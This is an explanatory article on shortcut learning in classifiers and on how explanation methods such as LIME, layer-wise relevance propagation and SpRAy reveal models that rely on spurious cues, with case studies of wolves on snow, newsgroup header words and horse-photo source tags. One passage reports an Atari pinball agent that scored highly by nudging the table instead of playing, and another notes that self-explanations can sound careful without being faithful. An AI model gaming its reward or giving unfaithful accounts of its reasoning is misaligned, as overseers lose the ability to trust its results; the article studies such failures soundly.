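# Using explanations to find where a model's decisions depart from its intended task

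## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories, such as X-rays into healthy and diseased or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Its builders usually judge it by how often it correctly labels examples they kept out of training. It can score well on this test even when it relies on something irrelevant to the task, such as the snow behind a wolf or a photographer's tag under a horse. Researchers call this shortcut learning or the Clever Hans effect, and *Model Science* (2025) uses the phrase "right for the wrong reason".

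Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared to add, read and name dates by tapping a hoof, for strangers as well as for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran his own tests that autumn and published them in German in 1907, with an English edition, *Clever Hans*, in 1911. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% when nobody present did. In large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could still see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners jerked their heads up very slightly at the expected tap, so he made the movement deliberately to test whether it was Hans's cue to stop. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

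### What a test score leaves open

Hans did answer correctly, but his answers didn't show how he reached them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares them to a model's accuracy score, which also doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. A few terms help describe this problem precisely. The *intended task* is what the people who build or use a model want it to decide, and the evidence they would accept for that decision. A *spurious cue* is an input feature that correlates with the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the intended task. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious cue. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct answers on data that comes from the same source as the training data but wasn't used in training.

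Suppose someone wants a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs by looking at the bird. Half the photographs show each kind. In both the training and held-out data, water appears behind 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds. One classifier has learned to answer "waterbird" whenever there is water in the picture. On 1,000 held-out photographs, it correctly labels 475 of the 500 waterbirds and 475 of the 500 landbirds, so its accuracy is 95%. Another classifier uses bills and feet and is 90% accurate. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the first classifier, even though it ignores the birds. If users then photograph birds in an aviary with no water in sight, the first classifier labels every bird a landbird and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the second classifier's accuracy stays at 90%.

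In general, if two classes are equal in size and the cue appears in a share p of one and a share q of the other, a rule that uses only the cue has an accuracy of ½p + ½(1 − q). A random split gives the training and held-out data the same p and q, apart from chance differences. Collecting more held-out photographs from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the same 95%.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance once position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels would also have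 worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller, so test images from the same source can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) provides a larger example, a dataset called Waterbirds that combines photographs of birds with new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the training waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test photographs are split evenly between the two backgrounds. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test data, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

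The two figures are compatible because the average weights each combination by its share of the training data, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains. The average therefore approximates accuracy on test data from the same source. Waterbirds on land supply only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs, so a model could get every such bird wrong and lose little more than one percentage point. The 60.0% also shows that the network relied on background only in part, because a pure background rule would score zero on a mismatched combination. The dataset is still in use. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) raised accuracy on the worst combination to 89.5% by adding generated images of under-represented kinds of scene, without needing anyone to label the backgrounds.

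Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts, because it adjusts the model to make fewer errors on labelled examples, and the labels don't indicate which features should count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that models tend to pick up a cue when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. It also distinguishes cues that exist in the world (waterbirds live near water) from cues that data collection creates, such as a signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird photographs.

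A spurious cue can improve a model's test result. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added coughs only to the clips labelled "happy" in a set of speech recordings. The classifier's AUC for happiness, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Real recordings can contain such cues by accident. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent segments of the recordings. Background noise is the likely explanation, though the pauses might also carry information about the illness, and the accuracy score does not show which the classifier used.

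### Kinds of explanation

People who want to know how a model decides therefore need more than its score. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits that used explanations have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious failures in accurate models.

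Some models, such as short lists of if-then rules or small decision trees, are readable by design and need no separate explanation. Most image and language models are not readable in this way, so researchers compute a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a decision worked out after training. The most common kind is *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. A *heatmap* displays these scores over an image by highlighting the influential pixels. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to get the scores. Researchers can delete a word and see what happens to the output, calculate how steeply the output changes with each input, fit a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single example, or trace the output back through the network layer by layer. A *prompt-level explanation*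 scores the influence of the words, sentences or components of the prompt that a user gives a language model.

*Concept-based explanation* uses notions that a specialist would recognise instead of pixels. Lee and colleagues describe models whose output depends on concepts that experts have labelled; on knee X-rays, experts could improve such a model's results by editing the concepts it had predicted. *Training-example ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a decision. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got a refused loan approved. A language model can also write a *self-explanation*, an account of why it gave its answer.

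An explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that it looks convincing to a person, without being *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes what drove the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that claims that a model is readable by design must be verified too. Since every explanation simplifies, they think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness and would rather assess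 how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

A model's explanation of its own reasoning can sound careful without showing how the model reached its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that training models to write out their reasoning may make them better at sounding careful but no better at making their actual computation visible.

Heatmaps can highlight a feature whether or not it was useful in training. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three versions of the same cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark lay over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it lay over half of the dogs and half of the cats, and the third had no watermarks. The researchers then applied five attribution methods to test photographs with the watermark added. The watermarked area received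 about twice the importance of an average pixel, whichever version the classifier was trained on. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue or noise during training explained at most 3% of the variation.

Changing the test data separated the classifiers far more clearly. Those trained with the informative watermark fell from an AUC of 0.92 to 0.79 when it became uninformative, while those trained with the uninformative watermark stayed at 0.89. Clark and colleagues compared the size of the importance scores and ignored their sign, so a map that shows which class each pixel favours might do better. Still, a bright watermark on a heatmap is little more than a reason to test whether the classifier relies on it.

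### From a suspected cue to a verdict

The inference from an explanation to the claim that a model has departed from its task runs in three steps:

1. An explanation suggests a cue.
2. An *intervention test* confirms that the model uses it: someone adds, removes or changes the cue and measures whether the output changes.
3. A person who knows the task judges whether the cue is legitimate.

Pfungst went the same way. Watching the questioners gave him the head movement as a candidate, and moving his own head confirmed it.

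Intervention tests need controls. Pfungst could rule out that the blinders had simply upset Hans, because the horse answered well in them whenever the questioner stood in view. A common test for models is erasure, which deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. Zhao and colleagues note that all methods of this type tend to produce inputs unlike the original data, so the output may change only because the input has become strange. Replacing one natural background with another avoids some of this problem, and so does deleting an unrelated patch of equal size for comparison.

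A test can also distinguish two features only if it varies them separately. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no men in other professions. A component that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Only sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors can show which.

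Suppose a perfectly faithful explanation, backed by careful tests, shows that the bird classifier decides by background. This is a shortcut if the task is to identify birds. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that if the task is to sort the photographs by habitat, the background is the proper evidence and the bird is the spurious cue. The model, photographs and explanation are the same for both tasks, so the explanation alone cannot establish whether relying on the background is a shortcut.

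Researchers do not share a neutral criterion that could replace a person's judgment about which correlations are spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers mean by the term. Only 12 used the statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal. The others mostly objected that a cue fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is not what a human would use (53), and some gave more than one reason.

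Each objection depends on what someone wants the model to do. A cue that works on photographs from another city may fail on photographs from another continent, so whether it holds up on new data depends on which data one has in mind. Human practice isn't a safe standard either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in medicine one may want a model to do better than people, in which case a cue that no doctor uses might be a discovery. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intended.

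Readers can ask four questions about any report of a shortcut: what people wanted the model to decide, what the explanation showed, how anyone confirmed that the model relied on the cue, and what the finding does not establish. Even when a cue is well confirmed, much remains unknown, such as how often the model relies on it outside the tested examples and which other cues it uses.

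## A wolf detector that looked for snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe a classifier that labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow behind it. They gave it this flaw on purpose, to see whether people would notice once they had explanations of its decisions. The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method the paper introduced. LIME explains one decision at a time by building a simple model that imitates the classifier on similar inputs. It works with any kind of classifier because it only needs to run the classifier and record the outputs.

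### How LIME explains one decision

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or *superpixels* (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) in a photograph. The classifier may use something far less readable, such as long lists of numbers that represent words, but the explanation refers only to these parts.

Next, LIME makes many copies of the input and removes a random selection of parts from each. *LIME*, a blog post that Ribeiro published in April 2016, uses the sentence "I hate this movie", which yields copies such as "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". To remove superpixels from a photograph, LIME paints over them, either in grey or in their own average colour. LIME then runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the class in question.

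According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), LIME by default makes 1,000 copies of a photograph, and each superpixel has a 50% chance of being removed from each copy. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A copy that has lost half of its superpixels gets about half the weight of the intact photograph, and one that has lost three quarters gets about 14%.

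Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the scores. This model has a constant and one weight for each part, and it predicts a copy's score by adding the constant to the weights of the parts still present. Ribeiro and colleagues write the general aim as:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, x is the input and g is a candidate from G, a family of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the candidate with the lowest total. For linear models, L is a weighted squared loss:

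L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ has a one for each part a copy keeps and a zero for each part it lacks. The proximity weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and the width σ determines how fast. Ω allows at most K non-zero weights, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the best K parts would take too long, so LIME picks them with the Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes many weights to zero. It then refits the weights of the chosen parts by least squares.

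Suppose a photograph of a wolf has only two regions, the snow and the animal. The table gives the wolf scores of two imaginary classifiers as LIME removes the regions.

| Snow | Animal | Classifier that relies mostly on snow | Classifier that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| removed | present | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| present | removed | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| removed | removed | 0.10 | 0.10 |

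For the classifier that relies mostly on snow, removing the snow lowers the score by 0.75 and removing the animal lowers it by 0.05, whether or not the other is present. A constant of 0.10 and weights of 0.75 for snow and 0.05 for the animal therefore reproduce all four scores exactly, however much each copy counts. Anyone who wanted a wolf detector could see from these weights that the classifier relies mostly on the wrong feature.

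No linear model can reproduce the scores of the classifier that needs both regions. If all four pictures count equally, the best fit gives each region a weight of 0.40 and predicts 0.70 for the intact photograph instead of 0.90. With LIME's default proximity weights, the picture without either region hardly counts, and each region gets a weight of about 0.80. Both pairs of weights are valid, because when parts interact, their importance depends on how much each altered picture counts. A user who runs LIME once sees only one pair.

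### The experiment with wolves and huskies

The classifier was meant to tell wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception, an image network made by Google. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This is good evidence that it relied on the background, though it may have responded to brightness more than to snow itself. LIME can't distinguish between the two, because it highlights a patch of the image without showing which property of the patch affected the prediction.

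The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students wrote down whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

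Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Those last two numbers total 28, so at least one student mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

The change is large, but the study had no control group. The same people answered twice about the same photographs, and some might have noticed the snow without any explanation, because they looked again or because they were asked how the classifier worked. A group that saw the photographs twice without explanations would have shown how many people notice the snow anyway. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the study did not test whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one as well.

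Ribeiro and colleagues planted the flaw and knew what to look for. Their result is evidence that people can recognise a blatant shortcut when an explanation highlights it, but they didn't test how often LIME uncovers a shortcut that nobody suspects. Later researchers studied that question with controlled tests of attribution methods.

### A flaw that nobody planted

The same paper has a less famous example that is somewhat better evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion messages that has long been used to compare text classifiers. They trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to use the words in a message to tell whether it was about atheism or Christianity. It labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. Yet when they ran LIME on one message, the words with high weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from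 the message header and have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so that word alone was enough to classify about a fifth of the training messages almost without error.

Ribeiro's blog post describes a similar result for a different classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) with 92.4% accuracy. It also explains why testing on held-out messages did not reveal the problem: "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of them too, and only two of the messages containing it were from the Christianity class. For one message, the random forest gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as expected from the weights. This intervention test confirms that the random forest used the header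 words, at least in that message.

Removing the headers from the data did not solve the problem, because the support vector machine then relied on the names of people who posted often. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other texts. People in an earlier study had examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection without noticing the problem.

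To find out how much such words mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They used these pages to compare the original classifier with one trained on newsgroup data from which they had removed many of the suspicious words by hand.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
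| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned little that helped it classify them, despite its higher held-out accuracy. The shortcut does not explain its entire drop in accuracy, since the cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on the web pages. That loss may have occurred because the cleaned classifier still used some spurious words, or because web pages are written differently from newsgroup messages. The fairest measure of the cleaning's effect is the 11.7-point difference between the two classifiers on the same pages.

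### Picking examples and fixing the classifier

One explained message can raise a suspicion about a classifier, but people rarely have time to read an explanation of every message. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed *submodular pick*, a way to choose a small set of messages to read. LIME first explains every message, and the weights go in a table W with a row for each message and a column for each word. The importance of word j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), so words that matter in many explanations score highly. The value of a set of messages is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted once.

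Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "Host" 2, "Jesus" 2 and "Re" 1. Message A's explanation contains "Posting" and "Host" (total 5), message B's contains "Posting" and "Re" (total 4), and message C's contains only "Jesus" (total 2). The procedure picks A first. B would now add only 1, because the reader has already seen "Posting", while C would add 2. So the procedure picks C next, even though B has a higher total.

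Finding the best possible set of messages is computationally hard in general, but a good approximation is available because the problem is submodular, meaning that a message adds less the more the set already covers. Adding the most useful message at each step therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable coverage of the words that LIME found. A cue missing from the explanations will not influence the choice, and a rare cue may be left out in favor of common ones if the reader has time for only a few messages.

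Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between the original and the cleaned classifier. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for at most six messages, and each explanation contained at most six words. Some workers saw LIME's explanations, while others saw explanations from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the classifier changes its answer. The researchers chose the messages either at random or by submodular pick, which made four conditions with 100 workers in each.

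The workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four conditions, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick. The experiment had no condition without explanations, but its design is stronger than the wolf experiment's because it compares conditions. Since the simpler method also worked well, much of the benefit seems to come from seeing influential words at all, and less from how LIME finds them.

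In another experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each worker saw ten messages, each with ten words highlighted, and marked the words the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers. Ten people in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, producing 50, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

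With submodular pick, the workers removed about 200 words along each path from the first round to the last, compared with 157 when the messages were chosen at random, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68. LIME provided the candidates, and the workers decided which words had nothing to do with religion. The better results on new pages suggest that the workers were mostly right.

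### How far to rely on the weights

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on review classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten words per decision, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words. The researchers also described cases where LIME would fail. If a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", the cue is spread over the whole picture and no set of patches can express it. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no short linear model that is faithful to it. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits and reporting the result to the user. They had no version of submodular pick for photographs, because a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

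LIME's developers expected it to be "fairly robust to sampling noise", but this proved too optimistic. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on the same tumour record with the same classifier, asking for the five most important of 30 features. Only three features appeared every time. The results were worse for a network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs per patient. Pairs of runs agreed on the most important input only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. Their modified version, S-LIME, checks whether the leading feature would probably stay ahead of the runner-up with a fresh set of altered copies of the record. If not, it makes more copies. S-LIME named the same top input in every run for both patients, but it was allowed up to 100,000 copies, while ordinary LIME used 1,000.

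Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including LIME co-author Sameer Singh, proposed another remedy in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). They calculate a range of uncertainty for each weight, so a user can at least see when two features are too close to rank. They also estimate how many more copies are needed to narrow the range. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many copies. Their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP, a related method that takes its weighting from game theory.

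With enough copies, LIME settles on one answer, as Garreau and Mardaoui proved for photographs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that answer meaningful for linear text classifiers and simple decision trees. But a stable answer can still be wrong. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) applied a version of LIME for numerical data to the function f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, whose inputs also included eight features that had no effect. With the proximity width at 1, LIME correctly gave those eight features weights of about zero, but it gave x₁ and x₂, which have equally strong effects, weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. With the width at 0.53, the weight of x₂ also fell to about zero. Garreau and von Luxburg had no principled rule for choosing the width.

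For photographs, LIME's weights also depend on how the image is divided into patches, called superpixels, and on the colour used to hide them. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch that matters may still get a weight near zero if it looks much like the colour LIME paints over it. This could happen with evenly white snow, because the replacement, the patch's average colour, would also be white. They also studied a detector that responds only when an entire shape is visible. If the shape falls across p patches, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two patches and 0.06 for five. An animal cut into many patches could therefore seem less important than a background left as one patch.

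*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of dividing up biological images and found that the highlighted areas varied strongly with the method. LIME's default method agreed least with the areas that a person had marked as relevant. That makes its explanations less plausible, but not necessarily less faithful, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a shortcut ought to disagree with the person.

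LIME is still widely used. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues, counts it among the most prominent methods that work with any model, and PromptExp, which scores the parts of a language model's prompt, cites the 2016 paper. Knab and colleagues wrote the survey partly to help people choose among LIME's many modified versions. One version, in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), replaces the linear model with a non-linear one, which imitates classifiers more closely but is harder to sum up as one weight per part.

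LIME's altered copies may be the larger problem. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) explained 250 decisions of a classifier trained on census records, comparing LIME's usual artificial records with real records similar to the one being explained. Switching from artificial to real records changed the most important feature in 90% of cases. A second draw of real records changed it in only 8%, so chance explains little of this. On real records near the one being explained, the model fitted to artificial records also had about 2.7 times the squared error of the model fitted to real ones.

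Burger cautions that the experiment doesn't identify the cause, because the two procedures differ in several ways, and that a changed ranking doesn't show which ranking is right. Shuffling features among the real records changed the top feature in up to 20% of cases with hardly any loss of fit. Because different sets of weights can imitate the same classifier about equally well, a good fit can't confirm that the top feature is the cue that matters most.

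Research from 2025 raises the more basic doubt that an explanation may justify an output after the fact instead of reflecting how the input led to it, a problem called *explanatory inversion*. In tests on synthetic tables, images and texts, LIME and SHAP were both prone to this, particularly when the data contained spurious correlations, which is when someone looking for a shortcut would use them. The proposed remedy is to add intervention tests. Deleting "Host" and "NNTP" from the atheism message was a simple example of such a test.

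## Horse photographs recognised by a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues describe a shortcut that, like the newsgroup headers, nobody had planted. They compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to test image classifiers. The models had to recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. One was a *Fisher vector* classifier, an older design that turns small patches of a photograph into statistics and adds up weighted evidence from them. The other was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL photographs.

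The usual measure for this collection is average precision, which is high when a model ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't. Across all 20 kinds of object, the network averaged 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. Their scores for horses were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%, which gave no reason to suspect that the two models recognised horses differently.

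### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Lapuschkin and colleagues explained both models with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the input. LRP needs access to the model's internal connections but, unlike LIME, does not need altered copies of a photograph.

A neural network computes its score in layers, and each neuron combines signals from the layer below. LRP starts from the score and works backwards. At each neuron, it divides the relevance that has arrived there among the neurons below, in proportion to what each contributed:

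Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is how much neuron i in the layer below contributes to neuron j, typically the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. The outer sum adds up the relevance that neuron i receives from all the neurons it feeds into.

Suppose a small network gives a photograph a horse score of 10. Two neurons feed the output. One responds to lettering and contributes 8, and the other responds to legs and contributes 2, so their relevances are 8 and 2. The lettering neuron gets three quarters of its input from the corner of the photograph and the rest from the centre, while the leg neuron gets one quarter from the corner and the rest from the centre.

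| | Corner | Centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance from the lettering neuron | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Relevance from the leg neuron | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Relevance of the region | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 |

The total stays at 10 in every layer because the fractions at each neuron add up to one. For a whole photograph, the relevances Rₚ of all pixels p must sum to the model's output f(x), or Σₚ Rₚ = f(x). This lets us add up the relevances in a region and say that the corner accounts for 65% of the score.

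The requirement doesn't guarantee that the division is right, since 5 for each region would also add up to 10. LRP is a family of rules that divide relevance differently. For the network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that treats supporting and opposing contributions separately. For the Fisher vector classifier, they spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, which produced coarser heatmaps. A suspicion from LRP therefore needs an intervention test as much as one from LIME.

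### The tag on the horses and the car

For one horse photograph, the network's heatmap concentrated on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a *source tag*, a small copyright notice. Lapuschkin and colleagues then looked through the collection and found similar tags, unnoticed for almost a decade, on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online source of horse pictures.

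They edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, which showed that it had needed the tag, while the network's score hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier did not label it as a horse until they pasted in the tag, so the tag could produce the label without any horse. The untagged picture served as a control, showing that the meadow alone was not enough.

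A comparison across the test photographs gives a better idea of how often the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, which a few edited pictures can't show. The classifier found a much larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. Still, four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier could not have reached an average precision of 80% from the tag alone.

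The classifier also used some cues from the objects' surroundings. Many of the remaining horses were at jumping competitions, and the heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. For boats, the classifier relied on water in the lower part of the photograph. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it scored "boat" very low and classified the image as "aeroplane".

They attribute the difference between the models partly to the models' design. The Fisher vector classifier computes separate statistics for eight overlapping areas of the photograph, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The network had also learned from the zebras and sorrel horses in ImageNet, where the tag didn't help. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

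### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a cue that appears in a fifth of the photographs is easy to miss in a small sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps for a class by similarity. It computes a heatmap for every photograph, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size (20 by 20 in their experiments) and links each one to its nearest neighbours. It then looks for groups with many internal links and few links to other heatmaps.

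To estimate the number of groups, SpRAy uses the matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps are linked and D records how many links each one has. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. Suppose four heatmaps form two linked pairs, with no link between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so SpRAy looks for such a jump.

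For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other features of riding competitions, and two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape. The two tag groups share the same cue, so a group is not always a distinct strategy, and a person still has to interpret each one. Neither grouping the photographs by appearance nor grouping the network's heatmaps separated the tagged photographs.

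Lapuschkin and colleagues also used SpRAy to find a shortcut in the network that they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded non-square photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. This added plain blue bands above and below an aeroplane in a clear sky, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted these bands.

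To test the suspicion, they made the photographs square in other ways, by mirroring the content at the edges, cropping, or filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All of these lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue much less than a random colour. Plain borders of a suitable colour also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes. Noisy borders might have lowered scores simply because they are unlike anything in ordinary photographs, but that would not explain this increase. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplane and used the padding as additional evidence.

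The same paper describes a network that learned to play the Atari game *Video Pinball* and scored better than people, but its heatmaps showed no relevance for the flippers. It moved the ball only by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty, and sent it through a scoring switch repeatedly. On a real table, a few strong nudges would probably have ended the game. The network had no spurious cue to exploit, but its training rewarded a high score even when it did not play pinball the way people do.

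With SpRAy, a person has to decide which groups of heatmaps reflect a shortcut. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, partly automate that decision by training two more models. One learns the task from data in which the suspected attribute is balanced, and the other learns to predict the attribute. An image region counts towards a shortcut if the original model's heatmap agrees with the attribute model's heatmap in ways that the balanced model's heatmap doesn't explain. The method then groups these regions into recurring patterns. An auditor must name the suspected attribute in advance, so the method would not have found the source tag unprompted.

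### Models trained without labels, and sound

Developers often build classifiers on *foundation models*, large general-purpose models trained on data without task-specific labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models. They used an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. This method divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image.

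PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, rated pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on both images. A classifier built on this model was 88.6% accurate, averaged over patients with and without the disease. Yet in the more varied of its two data sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. This error rate doesn't prove that the text was responsible, but a test with truck photographs gives more direct evidence. CLIP, a general model that learns to match images with captions, relied partly on a logo in the corner of garbage truck photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two foundation models that had learned without captions relied on the garbage truck itself. Lettering often helps to match a photograph with its caption,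 so CLIP's training probably encouraged the shortcut.

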